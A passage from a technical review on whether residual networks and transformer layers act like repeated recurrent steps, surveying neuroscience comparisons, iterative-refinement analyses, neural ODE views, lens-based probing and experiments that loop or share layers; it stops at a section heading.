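A loop feeds its output back as input, so both must have the same shape. Image networks change the shape of their state several times. In Liao and Poggio's ImageNet network, the state goes from 56 × 56 positions with 64 channels to 28 × 28 with 128, then 14 × 14 with 256 and 7 × 7 with 512. Each change halves the number of values, which falls from about 200,000 to about 25,000. This network can therefore be at most four loops in a row, and the first runs only twice.

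Liao and Poggio handle the changes by treating each stage as a separate state. A connection between two states becomes active only at a set time, for example after the ninth repetition. The system therefore needs a clock, which is equivalent to a layer counter. Transformers avoid this complication because their residual stream has the same width in every layer.

To get rid of the clock, Liao and Poggio built what they call fully recurrent networks. All the stages run at the same time, each sends signals to the others in both directions, and the weights are the same at every step. With three stages, such a network had an error of 7.44% on CIFAR-10 after 5 steps and 6.86% after 10. A residual network with 110 layers had 6.61% and one with 1,001 layers had 4.69%, though both trained for 200 passes through the data and the recurrent network trained for only 60. This is a good result for so few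 steps, but the feedback from later to earlier stages has no counterpart in a residual network, so the result supports recurrent vision models in general more than the equivalence.

Highway networks, which Liao and Poggio describe as feedforward networks inspired by the LSTM, use learned gates from layer to layer. Each gate sets how much of the old state a layer keeps and how much new content it adds:

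$$h_{l+1} = (1 - g_l)\, h_l + g_l\, H_l(h_l)$$

The gate $g_l$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on $h_l$. A residual block drops the gates and adds its output to the full state. A highway layer with a constant gate is therefore a residual block with $F_l = g_l(H_l - h_l)$. The inference loop from earlier can also be written in highway form. Each new guess is 55% of the old guess plus 45% of the right answer, $x/1.5$.

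Unlike an LSTM, which uses the same weights at every moment, a highway network has separate weights for each layer.

### The comparison with the visual cortex

Liao and Poggio had a biological reason for their conjecture. The ventral stream, the pathway that recognizes objects in the primate brain, has only about half a dozen areas between the retina and the inferior temporal cortex, while residual networks have had up to 1,202 layers. If each area repeats its computation over time, the unrolled pathway would be much deeper than its anatomy suggests and might resemble a deep residual network.

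Neuroscientists at MIT looked for such repetition in macaque monkeys. They first tested two monkeys, human volunteers and AlexNet, an eight-layer image network, on 1,320 images of ten kinds of object. The monkeys did much better than AlexNet on 266 "challenge" images and about as well as AlexNet on 149 control images. The researchers then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex. For every 10 milliseconds of the response, they trained linear classifiers to identify the object from the activity, and noted when the classifiers became as accurate as the monkeys.

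This took 115 milliseconds for the median control image and 145 for the median challenge image. The first responses to both kinds of image arrived at almost the same time, so the delay arose later. AlexNet's last layers accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in the early responses, but less than 20% in the late ones. Four networks with more than 20 layers predicted the late responses better than three networks with eight layers, by 5.8 percentage points. CORnet, a recurrent network with only four areas, also predicted them better than the eight-layer networks. Showing a scrambled picture soon after the image, which should interrupt recurrent processing, impaired the monkeys' performance more on challenge images than on controls. This difference disappeared when they saw the image for 267 milliseconds.

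The results are good evidence that the brain processes hard images for longer, and recurrent connections are the most likely reason. The researchers did not switch those connections off, but said that future experiments should. The evidence for residual networks in particular is weaker. Two of the four deeper networks, Inception-v3 and Inception-v4, have no residual shortcuts, so the better fit may come from depth or from better recognition.

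The timing also fits poorly with a literal reading. Liao and Poggio estimate that one step of their models corresponds to 20 to 50 milliseconds in the brain. The extra 30 milliseconds for challenge images would then cover one step, perhaps one and a half. Their three-stage residual network, which produces its output at step 30, would need at least 600 milliseconds, but their fully recurrent network at step 5 would need 100 to 250 milliseconds, which fits the recordings.

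Loke, Seijdel and colleagues tested residual networks more directly in *A critical test of deep convolutional neural networks' ability to capture recurrent processing* (2022). They recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes (EEG) while 62 people sorted objects into five categories. Each of the 480 images appeared once followed by a mask and once without one. They also trained 50 residual networks, ten at each of five depths (4, 6, 10, 18 and 34 layers), and treated depth as the amount of recurrent processing. They then measured how much responses differed between groups of images, both in each network and in the EEG, and checked how well the differences in the network predicted those in the EEG.

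They expected deeper networks to fit the EEG better only without masks, because masks disrupt recurrent processing. But the networks with 10 or more layers fitted better in both conditions. Without masks, their advantage lasted throughout the period from 90 to 250 milliseconds after the image appeared. With masks, it disappeared only between about 122 and 174 milliseconds. All the networks, even those with four layers, fitted the unmasked recordings better than the masked ones, although the gap was larger for the deeper networks.

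Two other findings count against treating layers as stand-ins for recurrent steps. First, the networks with 18 and 34 layers did not differ significantly without masks, where more steps should have helped most. Second, the later half of the layers did not improve the fit in the three deepest networks, and in the 34-layer network the fit stopped improving at layer 9. If late layers corresponded to late processing in the brain, they should have improved the fit. All the networks also remained far below the best fit possible given the noise in the recordings.

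The behavioral results fit the analogy better. Without masks, people made few errors on any background, as the 34-layer network did. With masks, they did worse on cluttered backgrounds, as the 10-layer network did. Loke and colleagues conclude that residual networks capture some of the brain's recurrent processing but not other kinds, such as inhibition.

All 50 of these networks had untied weights, so the experiment compares shallow networks with deep ones but includes no recurrent network. Spoerer and colleagues compared a recurrent network with an untied version of it, and the recurrent network predicted people's reaction times better.

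## Refining one representation layer by layer

The claim that successive layers improve one estimate is weaker than equivalence, because it does not require the layers to apply the same function. In the inference task, where the right answer is 2, the tied loop used a correction factor of 0.3 at every step and reached 2.09 after four steps. If four untied blocks instead use the factors 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, their successive guesses are 2.70, 2.39, 2.15 and 2.02. Every block refines the same estimate, and the final guess is closer to 2 than the loop's, but no two blocks compute the same function.

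A loop can also repeat a function without refining an estimate. The parity loop applies the same function at every step, but its state after three bits is not a rough version of the final answer, because the fourth bit may flip it. Evidence that residual networks refine an estimate therefore doesn't show that they are recurrent.

### Estimates of the same feature

Deep learning is usually described as computing a new and more abstract kind of feature at each layer. Greff and colleagues apply this description only to whole stages of an image network. In their view, the first block of a stage makes a rough estimate of the stage's features, and the other blocks improve it. New kinds of features appear only between stages, where the network changes the size of its representation.

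They make this precise with a condition on averages. Let $a_i^k$ be the value of feature $i$ after block $k$, and $A_i$ the value toward which the feature converges. A stage preserves the meaning of its features if every estimate is right on average over the inputs $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[a_i^k - A_i\big] = 0$$

The same holds for block $k-1$, and subtracting one equation from the other gives $\mathbb{E}_x[a_i^k - a_i^{k-1}] = 0$. In a residual network this difference is the block's output $F_i$, which must therefore average to zero. A similar argument leads to highway layers. If a layer computes a fresh estimate and mixes it with the old one, the mixture stays right on average only if the two weights add up to 1, as they do in a highway layer.

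Greff and colleagues tested the condition on 5,000 ImageNet validation images, using a trained 50-layer residual network with four stages. In the first three stages, the average error was close to zero and its standard deviation fell from block to block. In the last stage, which has three blocks, the estimates were too low on average. They call this a probable weak link in the architecture, but it may also mean that the last stage doesn't refine its features in their sense.

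The success of the first three stages is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the images contain equal numbers of both. A block that adds −2 for cats and +2 for dogs reverses the meaning of the feature, but its average output is still zero. The standard deviation can also fall when the blocks aren't estimating anything. The true $A_i$ is unknown, so the output of the stage's last block presumably has to stand in for it. If each of four blocks added +1 or −1 at random, the standard deviation of the distance from that final output would be 1.73 after the first block, 1.41 after the second and 1 after the third.

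The images that activate a filter are more direct evidence of preserved meaning. Greff and colleagues reproduce an example from the first stage of a 50-layer network. Of the nine image patches that activated one filter most in the first block, three showed light sources and six showed reflections. In later blocks, eight of the top nine showed reflections, so the filter became more selective while still responding to the same kind of feature.

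### Moving down the loss gradient

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, define refinement by its effect on the loss. If the output of the last block is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\mathcal{L}(h + F(h)) \approx \mathcal{L}(h) + F(h) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h}$$

where $\mathcal{L}(h)$ is the loss that would result if the classifier received $h$ directly. Training lowers the left side. It therefore favors blocks whose output has a negative dot product with the gradient, which means that the block moves the state downhill on the loss. Repeating the expansion for earlier blocks adds one such term per block. Gradient descent usually moves weights, but here each block moves the activations.

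If the loss in the inference task is $\frac{1}{2}(z-2)^2$, its gradient at the first guess of 3 is 1, and the first block of the tied loop adds −0.45. The expansion gives a drop in loss of 0.45, but the actual drop is 0.35. The approximation improves as the steps get smaller.

Jastrzębski and colleagues trained four kinds of residual network to classify small photographs and measured the cosine between each block's output and the gradient. The cosine is −1 if the output points straight downhill and 0 if it is perpendicular to the gradient. It was consistently negative, especially in later blocks, and was about −0.1 for the last block of a 110-layer network. The state there has 8 × 8 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, so a random direction would typically have a cosine within 0.02 of zero, and the alignment is not due to chance. But only about 1% of the output's squared length lies along the gradient,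 and the measurement doesn't show what the other 99% does.

In two of the networks, only residual blocks and simple averaging came between the first layer and the classifier. The first block in these networks changed the state drastically, with an output up to twice as large as its input, and removing it ruined the accuracy. Later blocks made small changes, and removing most of them hardly affected accuracy. The other two networks had extra convolutional layers between stages. These layers built many of the new features, so the residual blocks mostly refined existing ones. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that residual networks both build new features and refine existing ones.

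They also looked at which images the last blocks help. They called an image borderline if a change of less than 10 percentage points in probability would flip its classification. The next block corrected a large share of these images but somewhat increased the loss on images that were already classified correctly.

A negative cosine shows that a block helps reduce the loss, but not how. The network that subtracts a twelfth of the input in every block also reduces the loss at each step, though it doesn't correct errors. Jastrzębski and colleagues say that a truly iterative procedure must apply the same function each time, and they tested this separately by running a trained block for extra steps.

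### Many short paths

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, interpret the same architecture without refinement. If three blocks simply multiply their input by $a$, $b$ and $c$, the network computes

$$(1+a)(1+b)(1+c)\,h = (1 + a + b + c + ab + ac + bc + abc)\,h$$

Each of the eight terms is a path that enters some blocks and skips the others. A network with $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths, which Veit and colleagues compare to an ensemble, a group of separate networks whose outputs are averaged. With nonlinear blocks, the output doesn't split into separate terms, and Veit and colleagues concede that residual networks are not strict ensembles.

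Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) trained a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10 and then removed blocks. Removing any single block had no noticeable effect, except that removing one that changes the size of the representation caused a modest loss. Removing any layer from a 15-layer network without shortcuts reduced its accuracy to chance. Removing ten random blocks from the residual network raised its error from about 6% to about 20%, and removing twenty did severe damage. The error also rose smoothly as they swapped more pairs of blocks of the same shape. They argue that removing a block destroys half of the paths through the network, and the rest still work.

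Veit and colleagues also measured how much gradient each path carries. Paths through 5 to 17 blocks supplied almost all of it, although they make up only 0.45% of all paths. They then trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks in each training step, so long paths never occurred. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training.

Greff and colleagues argue that their account explains the removal and shuffling results. If every block receives a reasonable estimate of the same features, removing one block leaves the next with a slightly worse estimate, which it can still improve. They object that the ensemble interpretation doesn't explain how a block can handle input from a changing set of predecessors. A shared representation would explain this, and it is compatible with blocks that depend little on each other.

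Neither result requires the blocks to do similar work. If two blocks make small changes, then

$$h + F_1(h) + F_2\big(h + F_1(h)\big) \approx h + F_1(h) + F_2(h)$$

and the right side is the same in either order. One block might add evidence of wheels and the other evidence of fur, and they could still swap places. Shuffling does provide one clue about repetition, though. Blocks with identical weights could change places with no effect at all, apart from their normalization statistics. The error in Veit and colleagues' network rose with the amount of shuffling, so its blocks are not copies of one another.

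### Depth as continuous time

The residual update also resembles a method for solving differential equations. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, replaced the stack of blocks with a network $f$ that outputs the rate at which the state changes:

$$\frac{dh}{ds} = f(h, s)$$

Here $s$ is a continuous depth that runs from 0 to 1, and a standard solver computes the state at the end. The simplest solver, Euler's method, takes $N$ steps of size $1/N$:

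$$h_{n+1} = h_n + \frac{1}{N}\, f\!\left(h_n, \frac{n}{N}\right)$$

This is a residual network with a factor of $1/N$ in front of each block. A continuous flow can thus become a residual network, but *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (Sander, Ablin and Peyré, 2022) showed that the reverse doesn't always hold. In one of its counterexamples, a block with weight $\theta$ adds $\theta^2/N$, and the weights alternate between 1 and −1. Every block adds $1/N$, so the whole network adds 1 at any depth. A flow whose weight moves steadily from 1 to −1 and back passes through 0 each time, so it adds only 1/3, and extra layers don't close this gap. For the network to approach a flow, neighboring blocks must become more alike as the depth grows.

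Training can preserve this smoothness if it is there at the start. Sander and colleagues proved this for linear blocks when the initial loss is small and the weights of neighboring layers start within a distance proportional to $1/N$ of each other. *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (2023) extends the result to nonlinear blocks in a network where all layers start from the same random matrix. Neither result covers ordinary residual networks, because their layers start with independent random weights.

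Sander and colleagues also tried to save memory by recomputing the states backward from the output, which works only if each block changes the state very little. The method failed when they used it on the 23-block stage of a 101-layer network while training on ImageNet. It worked on a network that started out closer to a flow. They first trained eight blocks per stage with tied weights, so that each stage repeated the same step, and reached 73.1% accuracy. They then extended each stage to 100 blocks and let the weights drift apart in further training, which raised accuracy to 75.1%, compared with 77.8% for an ordinary 101-layer network.

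A flow corresponds to a recurrent network only if $f$ does not depend on $s$. *Neural ODEs as the Deep Limit of ResNets with constant weights* (2019) analyzes this tied case, in which the current state determines everything that follows and the flow can continue past $s = 1$. If $f$ depends on $s$, the same state can move in different directions at different depths. For example, $dh/ds = 1 - 2s$ raises every state by 0.25 in the first half and lowers it by 0.25 in the second. Adding $s$ to the state would turn this into a single fixed rule, but this is as trivial as adding the layer counter.

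Smoothness limits only how much each block differs from the next, so in a stack of 100 blocks, the first and the last can still be entirely different functions. Smoothness does make it plausible that one repeated block could replace a short run of neighboring blocks.

### Reading predictions from middle layers

In a transformer, the state has the same size at every layer, so researchers can decode the middle layers as if they were the last one. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this method, the logit lens, in a 2020 post titled *interpreting GPT*. A language model multiplies its final state by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary (50,257 tokens in GPT-2), and the logit lens multiplies earlier states by the same matrix.

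In a 48-layer version of GPT-2, the first layers produced nonsense or simple guesses, such as a word of the right part of speech. The middle layers often produced a good guess, which later layers adjusted. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the early guess was "oreceptor" and the later one was "oregressive". But some answers appeared suddenly in the last layers, as when the right next word was "plasma", repeated from earlier in the text.

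The post attributes the gradual change to shortcuts, which keep the states of different layers in the same coordinates, and to a training penalty on squared weights. Under that penalty, four changes of size 1 add 4, while one change of size 4 adds 16. This explanation does not require the layers to apply the same function repeatedly.

The logit lens doesn't work on every model. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), it gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, possibly because different layers represent the same feature differently. The tuned lens trains a separate linear translator for each layer to make the decoded prediction match the model's final one as closely as possible. With it, the predictions approach the final one smoothly, and each layer predicts the next token better than the one before. But if every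 layer needs its own translator, the individual coordinates don't keep a fixed meaning across layers, as they would under Greff and colleagues' definition.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to four open-weight models and described the models as guessing, then refining. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens accounted for more than 75% of the top guesses but only about a third of the final predictions. Later layers changed 60% to 80% of such early guesses, so "refining" here often means replacing one answer with another.

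The early guesses may also reflect the lens more than the model. When the state contains little information, a translator that must output probabilities does best by predicting each token according to how common it is. Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens with much weaker updates for the most frequent token, and that token still dominated the guesses at early layers. This rules out a bias from the lens's training data, but it doesn't show that later layers use the guesses.

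In one experiment that doesn't use the lens, they copied the state from a sentiment question (with possible answers "positive" and "negative") into a run on a multiple-choice question with options A to D. After a copy at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. After a copy at a late layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". By about the middle layers, then, the model has determined which answers are possible, and it selects among them afterwards. Unlike a lens, which shows only whether information can be extracted, copying states can show at what depth the information takes effect.

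Gupta and colleagues also found that easy tokens emerge in earlier layers. Words like "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, and nouns and verbs reached it near layer 20. When Pythia-6.9B correctly gave a three-token answer, the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12.

### Skipping layers and matching depths

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested whether later layers build on earlier ones. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten school math problems, skipped one layer at a time, and measured how much the contribution of each later layer changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later contributions a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them little, although it affected the model's output about as much. When they skipped a layer only for the first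 part of the text, layers in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, apart from a few at the top, so the second half works mainly on the current prediction.

Other measurements changed at about the same depth, around the middle of the network. The layers' contributions became smaller relative to the residual stream and switched from mostly opposing its direction to reinforcing it. The logit lens's predictions also began to approach the final prediction. Csordás and colleagues warn that a layer can erase old information and write new information at once, which comparing directions would miss.

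The weak dependence among late layers counts against fast error correction in the second half of Llama, but not against very slow correction. If we skip the first step of the tied inference loop, the guess stays at 3 and the next step subtracts 0.45 instead of 0.25. Every later correction is 82% larger than it would have been without the skip, because the loop responds to the remaining error. If the loop removed only 5% of the error per step, skipping a step would make later corrections about 5% larger. The weak dependence also fits a set of separate small adjustments, as in the ensemble reading.

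If a model solved the parts of a problem one after another, it should use its late layers more on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by how much each layer affects later tokens. They used math problems of graded difficulty and questions that chain together several facts, with 20 examples per level. The score didn't rise with the difficulty of the math problems or the number of facts.

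This result can be consistent with Gupta and colleagues' finding that depth varies with the task. They recorded the first layer at which a lens could read the final token, while Csordás and colleagues recorded which layers influenced later computation. A token may be readable at layer 5 of a model whose remaining layers still perform their usual computation.

Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the larger Qwen 2.5 14B. Layers matched best at the same relative depth, such as a third of the way through each model. The larger model thus seems to spread similar computation over more, smaller steps, as the continuous-flow reading would predict, with relative depth as the time variable. But linear maps compare the models' states, and different functions can produce similar states. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in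 the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) likewise concludes that how the state moves from layer to layer doesn't determine the computation behind it.

The pattern also appears in protein models. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the skipping tests on 26 models of protein sequences from seven families. Some predict the next element of a sequence, while others fill in hidden elements. In most families, skipping late layers had little effect on other positions, and in several this was clearer in larger models. In ESM3, which also takes protein structure as input, the earliest layers instead had the weakest effects.

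### How layers transform small changes

Several studies from 2026 treat the residual stream as a dynamical system and examine how a small change in the state grows, shrinks or turns as it passes through the layers. The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix that multiplies a small change in the incoming state to give the change in the outgoing state. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed this matrix for every layer of three language models on 1,000 text samples.

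In Llama 3.1 8B, early layers mostly rotate small changes into new directions, while late layers mostly stretch or shrink them along their existing directions. An index that equals 1 for pure stretching and 0.016 for random rotation rose from about 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. Much of the rise comes from the shortcut's identity term, without which the index stayed below about 0.20 at every layer. In OLMo 3 7B, for which an untrained copy was available, the early and middle layers rotated changes much more after training than before.

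Fernando and Guitchounts then multiplied the Jacobians of all layers together. Of the 4,096 directions in which the input to Llama's first layer can change, only about seven substantially affected the final state. In OLMo, the number was about 326 before training and 42 after. Repeating one contraction could produce such a bottleneck, but multiplying 32 different matrices could too.

They also tested more directly whether layers repeat the same function, by comparing the directions along which a layer writes most strongly with the directions to which the next layer is most sensitive. If two neighboring layers had the same Jacobian, this overlap would equal the overlap within a single layer, which averages about 0.55 in the late layers of Llama. The overlap between neighbors was at or near the chance level of 0.016, so neighboring late layers do not act as the same local map. They could still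 share a function, since one function can have different Jacobians at different states, as the XOR step does. But late layers change the state only a little, so a smooth shared function should have similar Jacobians at neighboring layers.

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, found something similar in the Pythia models. Training made each layer stretch small changes more, while the directions that consecutive layers stretch became less aligned. Farid also notes that language models have only 6 to about 100 layers, so concepts that describe endless repetition, such as an attractor (a set of states that a system converges toward), need versions for a finite number of steps.

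That caution applies to *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026), which proposes that layers behave like repeatedly applied functions that draw related prompts toward a common attractor at particular middle layers. Related prompts may well cluster at some layer, but the next layer applies a different function and can move the cluster. *Chaos in reason* (2026) therefore distinguishes the state's path across layers from its path across tokens, since only the path across tokens comes from running the same network again.

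## Whether trained residual networks repeat the same step

If an ordinary residual network works like a loop, some of its blocks should be interchangeable, even though its design doesn't make them share weights. Researchers have tested this by running a trained block more times than in training, replacing one block with another, and fitting a single shared block to the states of many layers. Others make the blocks share weights during training and measure how much accuracy the network loses.

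### Running a trained block again

The simplest test is to apply the last block of a trained network to its own output. Jastrzębski and colleagues did this for 20 extra steps with their 110-layer network. The activations exploded, so they multiplied the block's output by a scaling factor to keep the state near the region where the block worked well. With this factor, the loss on the training images fell from 0.0012 to 0.001, but the loss on the test images rose. Accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, but there were only 51 such images on average, so the gain was about five images out of 10,000.

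Scaling down the steps makes this a weak test. When the state hardly moves, a smooth block gives nearly the same output each time, so 20 small steps are close to one longer step in the same direction. That longer step could simply raise the probabilities of the answers the network already ranks highest, which would also lower the training loss and raise the test loss.

An iterative method repeats one function, and the repetitions converge. Lippl, Peters and Kriegeskorte, in *Can neural networks benefit from objectives that encourage iterative convergent computations?*, examined these properties separately. They first trained two small residual networks, one with tied weights and one without, to recover two hidden numbers from measurements that multiplied them by 1.5 and 0.75. Both networks approached the right answer smoothly. When the last block kept running, both went past the answer at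 about the same speed, like the network that subtracts a twelfth of its input in every block. The tied network repeats its step exactly and still diverges, so divergence alone shows only that the last step does not settle at the answer, not that the blocks differ.

Lippl and colleagues then measured six 101-layer residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, each with three stages of 16 blocks, using three indices.

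The Convergence Index measures how early a stage reaches its result. It is computed from the classification error when the state after each block is sent directly to the next stage, skipping any remaining blocks. The index is 0 if the error is at chance level after every block, and 1 if the first block already reaches the final error. All stages approached their final error smoothly.

The Recurrence Index compares the damage from removing an early block with the damage from removing the last one. In a loop with tied weights the two are equal, so the index is 1. The six networks scored close to 1 although their weights were untied. But removing any block except the first had a negligible effect, so a stack of small, unrelated adjustments would also score close to 1.

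For the Divergence Index, Lippl and colleagues ran the last block of each stage up to 16 more times. No stage was particularly robust to this, though the first was the most robust. They conclude that the networks approach their final estimate in a sequence of steps and would move away from it if the steps continued.

### Looping the middle of a language model

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, ran the same test on released language models without changing any weights. They chose a window of consecutive layers near the middle and treated it as one function $g$, which adds $F(x) = g(x) - x$ to the state. Plain looping applies $g$ to its own output $K$ times. With six passes, average accuracy over 16 tasks fell by 17.71 points to 37.89%.

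Their alternative divides each change by the number of passes:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \frac{1}{K}\,F(x_k)$$

The reasoning comes from viewing depth as continuous time, where a single pass through the window is one Euler step of size 1 along the flow $dx/ds = F(x)$. Plain looping takes $K$ steps of size 1 and ends at time $K$, while the damped version takes $K$ steps of size $1/K$ and ends at time 1, like the original pass.

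For example, if the update is $F(h) = 1 - 0.5h$, a single pass takes the state from 0 to 1, so the layers after the window have learned to work with a state of 1.

| Passes | Plain looping | Damped sub-steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 0.828 |
| Without limit | 2 | 0.787 |

The sub-steps approach 0.787, the exact position of the flow at time 1. They stay much closer to 1 than plain looping does, but still move away from it. A more accurate solution of the differential equation is therefore not necessarily a better input for the later layers, because training fitted those layers to the coarse solution.

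Chen and colleagues trained a toy network that behaves the same way. It has three residual layers and a state of two numbers. Its mean squared error was 0.015 in normal use. Using two sub-steps raised the error to 0.36, and eight raised it to 1.04. Two plain passes raised it to 2.88, and eight raised it to 335.

Some language models nevertheless gained from sub-steps. The method also mixes the window's original output back into the result, which keeps the state closer to what the later layers normally receive. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, rose by 2.64 points to 59.79% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Of 45 combinations of model and benchmark, 27 improved by more than 0.3 points and 12 changed by no more than that. The losses were mostly in small models that had learned from larger ones. The improvements are small in absolute terms.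 A gain of 2.01 points on GPQA-Main, a set of 448 difficult science questions, is nine more correct answers. On a larger Qwen3 model, Chen and colleagues chose the window before scoring anything, and accuracy rose by 0.19 to 1.14 points on eight benchmarks.

The effect of looping depends heavily on the size of the window. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, two sub-steps over the middle four layers raised average accuracy by 0.55 points, but two over the middle six lowered it by 0.82. Looping all 28 layers lowered it by 27.73 points, even with damping. The first layer then receives the average of the raw embedding and the finished state, an input that did not occur in training. Even a stack of identical layers might fail this test, because one large change split into two halves poorly approximates 28 small ones.

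Sub-steps divide one pass into smaller parts and recompute the direction of the same change at each part, so the gains do not show that the model reasons for longer. An extra step of the parity loop, by contrast, would process another bit. Plain looping does take more steps, and it hurts performance. Chen and colleagues also tried methods designed to find fixed points faster, but none reliably beat their own method, which they take as a sign that the middle layers are not a useful contraction.

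Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, found no significant benefit from a loop added without training. They re-ran nine of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B. Accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and from 76.0% to 76.6% on the harder MATH-500, but chance could explain both changes (p = 0.06 and 0.74). These results are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues, since a gain of one or two points is hard to distinguish from noise on a single benchmark. Chen and colleagues also saw their largest gains on a different kind of task, multiple-choice knowledge questions, whereas math problems require the model to write out a solution.

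### Putting one layer in the place of another

Swapping two layers tests more directly whether they do the same work. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) did this in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, using a 12-layer version of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. DINOv2 is a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token.

They first compared each token's state at every pair of layers and found groups of neighboring layers with similar states. An algorithm then divided the stack into such groups, which they call phases. With two phases, the boundary falls between layers 7 and 8. With three, the phases are layers 1–7, 8–10 and 11–12.

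To test whether the layers' functions were also alike, they replaced one, two or three layers with other layers of the same model. Accuracy on ImageNet held up when the replacements came from the same phase and collapsed when they came from another. The experiment tests the trained layers directly, without a new model in between, and it rules out one step repeated through all 12 layers. It is weaker evidence that layers within a phase share a function, because a network can also tolerate a swap if it barely needs the layer that was removed. The residual networks that Veit and colleagues tested, for example, tolerated the loss of a block. Deleting the same layers without replacing them would help separate these explanations.

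### Fitting one shared block to many layers

Jacobs and colleagues state their main claim as the Block-Recurrent Hypothesis. Let $f_\ell(x)$ be the state of a trained vision transformer after layer $\ell$, for an image $x$. The hypothesis holds with tolerance $\varepsilon$ if far fewer blocks than layers, $B_1, \dots, B_k$, can reproduce the state at every depth:

$$\mathbb{E}_x \big\| f_\ell(x) - \big(B_k^{(n_k)} \circ \dots \circ B_1^{(n_1)}\big)(x) \big\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad n_1 + \dots + n_k = \ell$$

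Here $B_j^{(n_j)}$ means that block $j$ runs $n_j$ times in a row. The loop must also use no more compute than the original network, which excludes the trivial loop that has a layer counter and computes every layer at every step. The definition sets no value for $\varepsilon$, so how well the hypothesis holds depends on the choice of error measure.

To test this, they trained Raptor, a substitute for DINOv2 with one shared block per phase. Each block has the same design as a DINOv2 layer. When trained only to predict the next state from the correct current state, Raptor reached just 3.9% accuracy on ImageNet because its errors accumulated in use, as in behavior cloning. Gradually switching to training on its own outputs raised the accuracy to 72.7%, and further changes brought it to 83.0% with three blocks.

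The comparison with the original uses linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the final state of a frozen network. The probes classified images, labeled every pixel with an object category, and estimated distances in indoor scenes.

| Network | Classification accuracy | Pixel labeling (mean overlap) | Distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two shared blocks | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Three shared blocks | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
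| Four shared blocks | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2, small version | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |
| DINOv2, the original | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |

Two blocks recover 96% of the original's classification accuracy, and three recover 98%. On pixel labeling, two blocks recover only 83% and three recover 91%, and even four do worse than the small version of DINOv2. The shared blocks reproduce the information needed to identify the main object better than they reproduce local detail.

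The shared blocks also receive their step number, which a small network in each block turns into scaling factors for the attention output, the feedforward output and the block's final output. The network has about 40,000 parameters, but it makes Raptor's update depend on time. During development it raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.2%, so Raptor gets most of its accuracy without it.

A repeated block can do different things at different depths even if it isn't given the step number. Suppose a network's first layer adds 3 and its second layer doubles, and all inputs lie between 0 and 2. After the first layer, every state lies between 3 and 5. One block that adds 3 to numbers below 2.5 and doubles the rest therefore reproduces both layers exactly, and its operation depends only on the state. Something similar might be possible in DINOv2, since Jacobs and colleagues found that the size of its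 states grows steadily with depth.

A good substitute therefore shows that a compact loop can follow nearly the same path on natural images, which limits how complicated that path can be. It doesn't show that the original layers compute the same function. Jacobs and colleagues provide the best evidence of this in a smaller experiment, where they fitted Raptor to trained and untrained vision transformers. The states of the untrained networks were easier to reproduce, even though their layers are random and have no learned function in common. Removing the shortcuts from an untrained network made the fit only slightly worse, so the small size of residual changes can't fully explain the good fit.

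How closely a network resembles a loop depends partly on how it was trained, so a result for one model need not hold for another. Jacobs and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-100 with different rates of stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen layers in each training step. With more skipping, the states at different layers became more alike, presumably because a layer can't specialize as much when its neighbors are often missing. The substitute, Raptor, also reproduced those states better, and the classification accuracy of both networks rose. Training became unstable at rates of 0.7 and above, and they excluded those runs. In another run, the substitute fit well until the network began to overfit its training images, and then the fit got worse.

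They also looked for signs of convergence in the largest version of DINOv2. Its states keep growing, so they don't reach a fixed point, but their directions turn toward the final direction and change little in late layers. Similarity to the final direction always reaches 1 at the last layer, so only the early leveling-off is informative. In a second test, they added small random disturbances to the state. Disturbances to the patch tokens affected the final direction less when more layers followed. For the classification token, disturbances in late layers had a larger effect. The layers may therefore act somewhat like a contraction on the patch tokens, but not on the classification token.

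### Sharing weights during training

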